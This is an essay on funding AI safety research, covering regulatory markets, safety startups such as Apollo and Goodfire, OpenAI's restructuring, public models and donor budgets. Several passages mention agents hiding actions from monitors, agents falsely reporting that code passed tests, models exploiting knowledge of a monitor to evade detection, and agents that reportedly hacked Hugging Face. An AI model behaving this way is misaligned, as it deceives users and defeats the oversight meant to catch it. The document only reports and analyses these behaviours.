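Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market for regulation. Governments would decide what level of risk is acceptable and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would reward regulators that find cheaper and better ways to check AI systems, but it could also reward the most lenient ones.

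Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how serious that danger is. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported that dirty plants met the legal limits. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran an experiment that assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their work. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. An AI audit market could copy this arrangement, but AI companies would lose the freedom the proposal gives them to choose their own auditors.

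### Doing safety research for profit

Some people who worry about AI think safety researchers should start companies. Geoff Ralston, who runs a venture fund for such startups, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety can't grow large enough through philanthropy or regulation alone. He points to cyber security, a $300 billion industry that made people willing to do business online. A nonprofit has to persuade donors in order to grow, whereas a company with a popular product can fund its growth from revenue or investment. The company's product will also reach businesses that would never read a safety paper.

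Customers also give quick feedback. A company selling a monitor that misses obvious mistakes will hear about it within weeks, while a researcher can persuade grantmakers for years that a method matters even if nobody uses it.

*The case for AGI safety products*, an essay from Apollo, applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It compares safety with solar power, another technology that moved from research into business. Its examples of suitable companies include Goodfire and Gray Swan, which combines red teaming with computer security. However, solar customers and researchers both wanted cheap electricity, whereas customers for AI safety products may want something much narrower than safety researchers do.

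Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a month and its monitor raises 200 false alarms. Engineers could improve the monitor by halving the false alarms, or by enabling it to catch an agent that deliberately hides its actions, which happens once in ten million sessions. The company would notice the drop in false alarms immediately, but would wait 83 years on average for an agent that hides its actions. Feedback from customers like this one would lead the engineers to work on reducing false alarms, even if the hidden behaviour would be catastrophic in a more capable model.

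Ralston accepts part of this objection. He thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and that these dangers need public investment.

The objection is weaker for deception that customers already experience. A programmer whose agent falsely reports that its code passed every test has a reason to pay for a lie detector. Research on such lies might also help with more dangerous ones, although a method that catches careless lies could fail against a model that has information about the monitor and uses it to evade detection.

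A safety product could also do harm. One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* worries that selling a tool to automate safety research would mostly make AI more capable. The commenter sees more promise in using a monitor to collect real examples of misbehaviour, but points out that these might contain customers' proprietary code. That could make the examples most useful to other researchers the hardest to share.

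### Selling a monitor to study scheming

Apollo is a good test of these arguments because it began as a nonprofit project and studies scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It has since raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, according to *Inside Apollo*, by Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact.

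Apollo's work reaches different buyers. AI developers want evaluations of their new models. Engineering teams at fast-growing startups and multinationals use Watcher, which monitors trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a month, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. That volume shows that businesses find the product useful, but gives little indication of how much they pay.

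Apollo does fundamental research on how scheming emerges. The findings could help every developer, including those that pay Apollo nothing, so customers have less reason to fund this research than any other part of Apollo's work.

Sales of Watcher may indirectly fund some scheming research. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* advertises that Watcher looks for deception and attempts to escape oversight as well as ordinary security problems, so a customer who buys it to stop leaks gets the other checks too. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the company uses experience from customers to improve its monitors, and publishes findings so that AI developers can improve theirs. Private sales would then help to produce a public good. The arrangement lasts only as long as the extra checks cost little, because a rival could leave them out and charge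 less.

Goodfire has a similar arrangement with a wider range of customers. Its *Our Series B* describes one set of tools that the company both uses for its own research and provides to customers. *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability*, by Work-Bench, a Goodfire investor, credits the company with halving the rate at which a language model made things up, and with finding a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a medical AI model. Goodfire's partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. A hospital that wants a better test for Alzheimer's can pay for better interpretability tools even if it doesn't care about using them to find deceptive models. Goodfire's safety research benefits as long as both jobs need the same tools. If they stop overlapping, the hospital's money will go to the tools that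 improve the Alzheimer's test.

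## What happened to AI labs founded without a commercial aim

Like Apollo after it, OpenAI began as a nonprofit and then looked for investors. It made the change in 2019, after a little over three years on donated money. Other labs have stayed nonprofit or public. The histories of these labs are evidence about whether people use AI built without a commercial aim and whether anyone will pay to build it. The answers can differ, since a model can have many users without finding a funder, or be funded by a government and hardly used.

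### A pledge of $1 billion

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google gave at least $50 million each. These contributions total at least about $239 million, roughly a quarter of the pledge.

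Donors didn't necessarily refuse to give the rest of the pledge. When the founders announced it, they said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. OpenAI also published its account of the donations while it was arguing for a new corporate structure and fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had reason to stress how little donors had given.

The lab came to believe it needed much more money. At first its leaders believed progress depended mainly on ideas from top researchers. They then found that models kept improving with more computing power, and by 2019 they estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, 73 times the cash the lab had received. Fortune (2019) adds that the nonprofit was at a disadvantage because many of its corporate rivals belonged to companies with cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for computing.

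OpenAI had also lost its biggest early donor, Musk, who reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018. OpenAI attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla's growing work on AI. A lab that relies on a few rich donors can lose much of its budget when one of them leaves, a risk that a company with a million subscribers doesn't face.

Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". For comparison, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised*, notes that the charity network United Way said it raised $4.6 billion every year. At that rate, United Way would raise $10 billion in a little over two years. The public does give sums of this size, but to familiar local causes. No one knows how much of that money an AI lab could have attracted.

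### Investors and the 100-fold cap

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. If a $10 million investment earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

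Investors also had to sign an agreement that the company's mission came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. The company still raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft, seven times as much cash as all the donors together had given. But the cap was a small sacrifice at the time for investors who expected an ordinary success, because very few investments return 100 times the money.

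The special terms became a problem when OpenAI wanted far more money. By the end of 2024 the company was saying that investors at this scale needed conventional shares. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the Japanese investment group SoftBank had committed $30 billion but could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure. Keeping the old structure might therefore have cost OpenAI $10 billion from a single investor, as much as its entire 2019 estimate for building AGI. SoftBank may have been bargaining, though, and might have paid in full anyway.

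### What the charity ended up with

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. It removed the profit caps, became a public benefit corporation, and gave ordinary shares to the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The chair of OpenAI's board valued those shares at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26%, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees and other investors at 47%. The foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

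Critics think the nonprofit got a bad deal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that profits above the caps would once have gone to the nonprofit, whereas now all shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit held most of the claims on future profits and received about a quarter of the company, although he grants that OpenAI's previous plan would have been much worse. His argument is most persuasive if OpenAI builds AGI, which could earn profits far above the caps. If OpenAI only becomes a very large software company, ordinary shares may be worth more than a right to whatever is left after investors have made their 100-fold return.

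Elon Musk sued OpenAI, claiming it had betrayed its founding purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits. Prospective donors to a new nonprofit AI lab therefore still can't be sure that a court would hold it to its promises.

The foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and $167 billion at the end, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's value has risen since. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes a November funding round that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and brought in 80 times as much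 as all of its cash donations. Even if sales of new shares have reduced the foundation's stake to 20%, the stake would be worth $250 billion at that valuation.

This wealth exists because investors expect OpenAI to make enormous profits, and almost none of it came from people who wanted to pay for non-commercial research. Most of it is in shares that the foundation would have to sell before it could spend the money. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It approved another $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it isn't subject to the rule that private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion.

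The OpenAI Foundation's wealth also gives it a reason to avoid work that would hurt OpenAI. If it paid for research that led to stricter rules and OpenAI's shares fell by 1%, it would lose $1.67 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* describes a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had pressed for OpenAI's charitable assets to stay in public service. The coalition worries most about the foundation's governance. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

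### Labs that stayed non-commercial

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has had an easier time with money because it had a very rich founder. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in Seattle in 2014 and paid for most of its early work. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million over five years for Ai2 to build open models for scientists. Nvidia, which is supplying about half, also has a commercial interest in the project, because people who download a free model often need Nvidia's chips to run it.

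Ai2's most useful product may be Semantic Scholar, a free search engine that covers more than 200 million academic papers. Ai2 also releases the training data and code for its Olmo language models, so other researchers can check what the models learned from. Most commercial developers that let people download their models keep the training data secret.

Volunteers on the chat service Discord started EleutherAI in 2020, without a rich founder, to build an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained their models on computers lent by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. In February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. It was among the largest language models that anyone could download, but within months Meta had shared a much bigger one with researchers. EleutherAI registered as a nonprofit in 2023, with backing from AI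 companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, and moved towards studying models instead of trying to build the biggest.

EleutherAI's main users are other developers. Hugging Face used EleutherAI's free testing software to run a popular public ranking of open models. Researchers use its Pythia models, which come with 154 saved copies from different points in training, to study how abilities emerge. Companies including Meta trained models on parts of its free dataset, the Pile. The Pile also contained a large collection of pirated books, and authors later sued several AI companies over them, so a lab without a commercial aim can still harm outsiders.

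LawZero is the most direct test of whether donors will pay for a safer kind of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt's research charity, Schmidt Sciences. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. A company could use it to estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. Its users would therefore be AI companies, which would have to accept some blocked actions even if the software were free.

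Switzerland funded an AI model, Apertus, through its universities. EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and its developers tried to respect website owners' requests not to use their text. Swisscom, a telecom company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers Apertus to businesses.

None of these four labs has a model that competes with the best commercial ones.

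### Three billion dollars and nothing to sell

Some private companies have raised far more money without any customers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He promised it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that protected it from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion that September at a reported value of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion, when it had around 20 employees.

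Safe Superintelligence and LawZero are unusually comparable because a world-famous AI researcher founded each, both promised a safer route to very capable AI, and neither had a product. Yet Safe Superintelligence raised about 100 times as much. The obvious difference is that its backers received shares and LawZero's did not. Part of the gap must also come from the size of the two plans, since building a superintelligence takes more computing than LawZero's early research, and LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, might not have been able to spend $3 billion.

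Investors didn't have to care about safety to buy those shares. OpenAI is now worth $1.25 trillion, so about a one in forty chance of matching that value would justify a price of $32 billion, ignoring the wait and dilution from later share sales. Investors could also hope that a bigger company would buy the whole team. Meta reportedly tried to do so in 2025, then hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

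Thinking Machines Lab provides a rough check on how much the safety promise mattered to investors. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it without making safety its only purpose, and in July 2025 it raised $2 billion before releasing a product. Its reported value of $12 billion was well below the $32 billion for Sutskever's company, so one can't rule out that investors paid extra for his mission, though it seems more likely that they were paying for Sutskever himself. Investors in both companies agreed to wait for revenue, but they did not agree to forgo it.

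### Getting people to use a public model

It is easier for a government to build a language model than to get people to use it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers governments a framework for deciding whether to build a model, buy access to one, or combine the two. It advises officials to ask at the start whether people will choose the model and keep using it, because a public model has to compete with commercial ones for attention and trust. The paper doesn't make such projects look easy, although its team had reason to, since it includes people who worked on Apertus and on SEA-LION, Singapore's public models for Southeast Asian languages.

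According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses through an API, a connection that lets a company's software use the model. All other suppliers, commercial or public, share the remaining 12%. The figure excludes people who download a free model and run it on their own computers, as many users of models like Olmo do. Price can't be what keeps businesses away from public models, since they are free to download. Commercial models are better at most tasks and come with support and finished products.

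A public model also goes out of date quickly. Lu and colleagues note that the major companies replace their models within months to about a year. Commercial developers can pay for the next version with revenue from the last one, but a public lab has to ask for more money, perhaps just as use of its current model is falling.

The amounts are modest for a government. Training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, spread over 4,096 chips. Lu and colleagues don't give a cost for it, but their figures for Olmo 3.1 work out at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, training Apertus would have cost about $12 million.

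| Model | Builder | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | Swiss universities | 6 million | $12 million |
| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion) | Ai2 | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| SEA-LION v3 (70 billion), adapted from Meta's Llama | AI Singapore | 76,000 | $150,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Lu and colleagues, estimates that the total computing for a model is 1.2 to 4 times the final run, because developers experiment first. That would put Apertus at $14–48 million, before salaries. If Switzerland trained a new version every year, the computing would cost each of its nine million residents $1.60 to $5.30 a year.

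A cheap public model can be expensive per user if few people use it. If only 1% of residents used the model regularly, it would cost $160–530 per user, compared with $240 for a year of a basic commercial plan, and the state would still have to pay to run it. If 10% of residents used it, the cost would fall to $16–53 per user.

User counts leave out some of what the Swiss paid for. The country now has people who know how to train a large model. Lu and colleagues report that the team aimed to show that a developer could respect data rights without giving up much capability, rather than to top the rankings. The team published its method for doing this and anyone can copy it, which makes it a public good even if nobody uses Apertus.

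Public models also have a better chance where companies have little reason to compete. Lu and colleagues suggest that governments avoid crowded uses such as programming and work on neglected needs instead. SEA-LION does this with languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. After users in the region said that large models cost too much to run, its developers cut the model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion in the fourth version. Thai and Indonesian partners have helped train the models and made local versions.

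Public ownership doesn't guarantee a trustworthy product. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot to answer residents' legal questions, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

### Borrowed models and public computers

Singapore's costs in the table are so low because Meta had already done most of the training. Meta used roughly 6.4 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 at the same size, and AI Singapore added a little over 1% to that. A public lab can save a lot of money this way, but it then depends on a company's willingness to give models away. This has already been a problem for AI Singapore, which had to train its first SEA-LION models from scratch, partly because the licence for the original Llama didn't allow commercial use.

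Governments also provide computers and let researchers decide what to do with them. Switzerland built a supercomputer called Alps, with 11,000 advanced AI chips, and according to Lu and colleagues its launch triggered the decision to train the model Apertus. Since 2024, the United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers and models from public agencies and private companies. The United Kingdom spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips similar to those in Alps.

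Public computers are large enough to train a model like Apertus, but other users have to wait while it trains. The training would take 6 million chip-hours, or about 46 days on Isambard-AI if it did nothing else. The same chip-hours could give 1,200 research teams 5,000 hours each. If a country mostly wants safety research, sharing the hours among teams will often be a better use of them, since many experiments need only a small model or one that somebody else has already trained.

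### How far behind is too far?

One possible reading of this record is that frontier AI costs more than donors will give. OpenAI's early years support this reading, as does the hundredfold funding gap between Safe Superintelligence and LawZero. Costs have also grown much faster than donations. OpenAI's $137 million in donations would have paid for 11 final training runs like that of Apertus, but it is about 1% of the funding round that OpenAI closed in November 2026. A government could afford more than any donor, but none of the public models in the table cost anywhere near as much as that round raised.

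The OpenAI Foundation is the exception because its shares in OpenAI are worth enough on paper to fund a frontier lab of its own. To do so, it would have to sell some of those shares and then compete with OpenAI.

The other reading is that these labs do useful work without matching the frontier. EleutherAI's record is the best evidence. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download the model can undo that training fairly easily. In 2025 EleutherAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on an alternative, which was to remove text about biological threats from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required, and the models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. They did not become noticeably worse at other tasks.

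Nobody would have bought that result. It is the kind of public good that donations should fund, and producing it required models with only 7 billion parameters.

I find no contradiction between these readings.

Investors who expect a return fund frontier AI, but a few million dollars still pays for useful research on much less capable models. Studies that need the most capable models are harder to do. Researchers can't learn from a 7-billion-parameter model how a far stronger one behaves when it has information about the monitor watching it, and filtering that works on a small model might fail on a large one that can work out the missing facts. A nonprofit can't train such a large model, even with time on a public supercomputer. It needs the companies to give it access to theirs, so Apollo's request for the same access as employees matters even to labs that have all the donations they can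 use.

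## What donors and governments spend on safety research

Donors who fund safety research are buying something for other people. Grants are stronger evidence of demand than survey answers because donors are spending real money, but grants reflect the preferences of very few people.

### A billion dollars from one funder

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

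Coefficient is hurrying to make grants partly because the head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. Coefficient also expects other donors to start giving large sums soon. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend that money well, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same grant in two years.

The table gives yearly amounts in US dollars, converted at approximate exchange rates. Where a government announced a sum for several years, the table shows an equal share for each year.

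| Funder | $ million a year | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over 1,000 | Commitments expected in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | Projection for 2026 from its first six months |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over 130 | Commitments close to final in 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 100 | Planned giving in 2026, including other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20–40 | Planned giving in 2026 |
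| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | Commitments in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 86 | Budget in 2025 (£66 million) |
| AISI's Alignment Project | 35 | Commitments in its first round (£27 million) |
| Safeguarded AI, from the UK research agency ARIA | 19 | Budget (£59 million over about four years) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 10 | Budget ceiling for its predecessor in 2024 |
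| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 7 | Budget (C$50 million over five years) |
| European Union | 3 | Budget for outside technical help with safety (€9 million over about three years) |

The total is about $1.75 billion, excluding the Alignment Project because several of the other funders contribute to it. Coefficient accounts for 57% and governments for 7%. Some money may be counted twice, since Longview mostly advises rich donors who also give through other funds. The EU figure excludes its general research grants and its spending on the officials who enforce its AI Act.

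These figures are for grants approved, not money paid. A funder normally counts a grant in full when it approves it, even if the money has to last for years, as with Coefficient's three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI. If recipients spent every Coefficient grant evenly over two years, they would spend half of the 2025 commitments and half of the 2026 ones this year, or about $676 million instead of $1 billion. Similarly, 凤凰网 reports that the OpenAI Foundation has paid out hundreds of millions of the $1 billion it approved over eight months for all its causes.

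Unlike donors, AISI spends much of its budget on its own staff, who test companies' models, and only part of it on grants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that government safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Donors may be adding to that difficulty. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, or nearly twice AISI's yearly budget, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

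### Compared with spending on computing

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and the rest on answering users. That estimate is about 42 times the $168 million that Coefficient, the biggest safety donor, committed that year.

Safety funding has grown about sixfold since then, but spending on computing has also soared. Early in 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion during the year, mostly in data centres and chips. Dividing that by the total in the table gives

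$650 billion ÷ $1.75 billion ≈ 370.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. The four companies rent many of their machines to customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, Amazon's share includes spending on warehouses, and a data centre lasts for years. If only a tenth of the money went to developing frontier models, the ratio would be 37 to 1.

Much safety research is theory or, like EleutherAI's filtering work, needs only small models, so even a ratio of 37 doesn't mean that it needs 37 times as much money. Still, Coefficient now encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets, and for higher salaries to compete for staff.

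### What counts as safety

Estimates of total safety spending differ widely because the field has no agreed boundary. Even for Coefficient in 2025, the public grants from two of its funds add up to about $400 million instead of $351 million, probably because those funds also pay for policy work and some work on other catastrophic risks.

The OpenAI Foundation's $130 million is harder to interpret because it covers more than AI safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs its "AI resilience" programme, lists four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cyber security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the money were split equally, model safety would get about $33 million. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now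 see it as one part of a larger problem. On that view, equipment that cleans the air in buildings is a defence against AI misuse, but a stricter count of safety spending would leave it out because it would also reduce ordinary flu.

The biggest disagreement is over companies' own research. If frontier developers together spent $65 billion on computing and used 2% of it for safety, that would be $1.3 billion, about three quarters of the table's total. Companies don't publish the figures outsiders would need to calculate the real percentage, and would struggle to calculate it themselves, because teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers are plainly a safety expense, but running them isn't research. People can therefore include or exclude all of this spending, depending on whether they want companies to look responsible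 or negligent.

The narrower count is more useful for measuring demand from donors and governments, because companies expect revenue from customers to fund much of their own safety work.

### Money, proposals and people

If donors want more safety research than they are getting, the shortage could be of money or of projects worth funding, and open calls for proposals provide some evidence on which. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applicants. An earlier programme offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets. It received over 300 applications and funded 20, or less than 7%, according to the institute's *Strengthening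 AI Resilience*.

A fund can have a low acceptance rate because it is short of money or because it receives few good proposals. Suppose two funds each receive 800 applications and accept 60. One funds all 60 of the good proposals it receives, while the other receives 400 good proposals and runs out of money after funding 60.

Researchers also consider their chances of getting funded when deciding whether to apply. A fund known to be generous will attract weaker applications, which lowers its acceptance rate, while one known to reject nearly everyone may put off good applicants. Many people send the same idea to several funders, so one project can count as two rejections and an acceptance. The best potential applicants may never apply because they already have jobs at AI companies.

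The shortlist is more informative, because the institute had already judged those proposals for relevance, feasibility and team ability. The average award was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that size would have cost about £18 million, or $24 million. Coefficient will commit that much every nine days in 2026. So if the 41 were nearly as good as the winners, the field had enough money to fund them. Expert reviewers may have found serious flaws in them, or other donors may have funded some later. To find out, AISI would have to publish the reviewers' scores and track the rejected projects.

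Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has therefore cut steps from its decision process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute.

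Some people in the field doubt the staff shortage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, gives away tens of millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two to choose among applications. Coefficient could presumably do the same, unless these people choose badly, in which case the fund shouldn't be using them. Well-known safety groups also say they could spend millions more.

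The two funders do somewhat different jobs. Coefficient increasingly tries to decide which organisations are missing and persuade people to found them, which takes much more time than choosing among applications. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals when it thinks the money would do more elsewhere. So a funder with plenty of money can still turn down a group that has a use for another $10 million.

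I think the evidence points to a shortage of experienced people more than of money, at least in 2026. This wasn't always true, and it could change quickly if one donor left.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up a charity called the Future Fund. The fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months and planned to give far more. It closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt because it had used its customers' deposits.

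The $32 million was small by today's standards, less than the $36 million that Coefficient gave a single group, Redwood Research, in November 2025. Most of the damage came from money that never arrived. The fund had led people to expect hundreds of millions of dollars, and some had changed jobs or hired staff because of it. The bankrupt company could also try to recover grants already paid, in order to repay its customers. One nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, decided to return $1.25 million.

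The collapse also hurt the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many of the field's donors and researchers have come from the movement. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes it as nearly discredited a few years ago and still dealing with the episode as it is about to receive new wealth.

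Safety research still depends on a handful of donors. If Coefficient halved its commitments, the field would lose $500 million a year, four times what all the governments in the table provide. A group with several donors has some protection. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. All three are in the table, so even a group with several funders relies on much the same small set of donors.

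### Donations that depend on AI shares

The next large donors will probably be people who own shares in AI companies. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each of Anthropic's seven founders, which would make their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth worth

7 × $3.7 billion × 80% ≈ $21 billion.

That estimate predated talks that valued the company at $350 billion, nearly double its previous valuation of $183 billion. If the founders had kept the same percentage of the company, their pledge would have been worth nearly $200 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market. The true figure is lower because Anthropic has since issued new shares. Employees have also pledged shares worth billions, and the company is matching their gifts.

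A pledge of shares is even further from money paid than a commitment to a grantee. The founders still have to donate the shares, a charity has to sell them, and someone has to choose what to fund. The share price can also change a lot in the meantime. A gift of ten million Anthropic shares was worth $1.2 billion on 4 December, at around $120 a share, but less than $830 million at the low point in November.

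Much of the money will go to other causes. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent 10% of their assets a year, they would spend around $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Giving even 5% of that to AI safety would more than double the total in the table.

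Other charities are already competing for this money. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign for farm animals that raised $2.3 million, helped by an offer to match $250,000 in donations. Donors used up the matching money in less than two days. The campaign's organisers hold informal dinners at AI companies to interest employees in animal welfare.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". She is referring to Redwood, which depends on donations and was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If AI shares crash, the budgets of groups like Redwood may also fall sharply.

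One advantage of this dependence is that AI shares rise when investors expect AI to become more powerful, which is also when the world most needs safety research. A donor who holds these shares will have more to give if AI advances quickly and less if it disappoints. But if the shares fall because of a disaster, the people who could investigate it might lose their funding just as governments and the public want an investigation.

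### Who chooses the questions

AI companies also pay for outside research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are partners. OpenAI explained that the project already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and that progress will benefit from independent researchers trying approaches different from its own.

Company money could influence the results of research or the questions it addresses. Contracts can protect the results fairly well. When OpenAI committed $2 million to research on children and AI in November, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and the right to publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

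Researchers' freedom to choose their questions is harder to protect. In August OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside projects. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the grants as a way for others to test, challenge and build on proposals the company had published in April. A recipient may conclude that a proposal is terrible, but OpenAI decided which proposals the grants would cover. A researcher who wants to study whether the company should stop training larger models would probably do better to seek funding elsewhere.

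Fellowships may influence researchers more subtly. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a growing number of programmes in which AI companies support outside researchers, sometimes with mentors and computing as well as money. A young researcher who hopes to work for the company afterwards has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody asks them to.

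Medical research gives some idea of how much company funding can bias results. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach a favourable conclusion than the others. Drug companies have a direct stake in a trial's result, whereas a company that funds research on deceptive models may want an accurate answer. I know of no similar comparison for AI safety research, so claims that company money does or doesn't bias it rest mostly on individual cases.

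The Alignment Project's first awards included one to LawZero, even though LawZero's Scientist AI is meant as an alternative to the kind of agent that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. AISI ran the selection, and outside experts reviewed the full proposals. A shared fund with independent selection therefore seems to give companies less influence than they would have over their own grants. In a similar arrangement, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google DeepMind and others are offering up to $1 million per project for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

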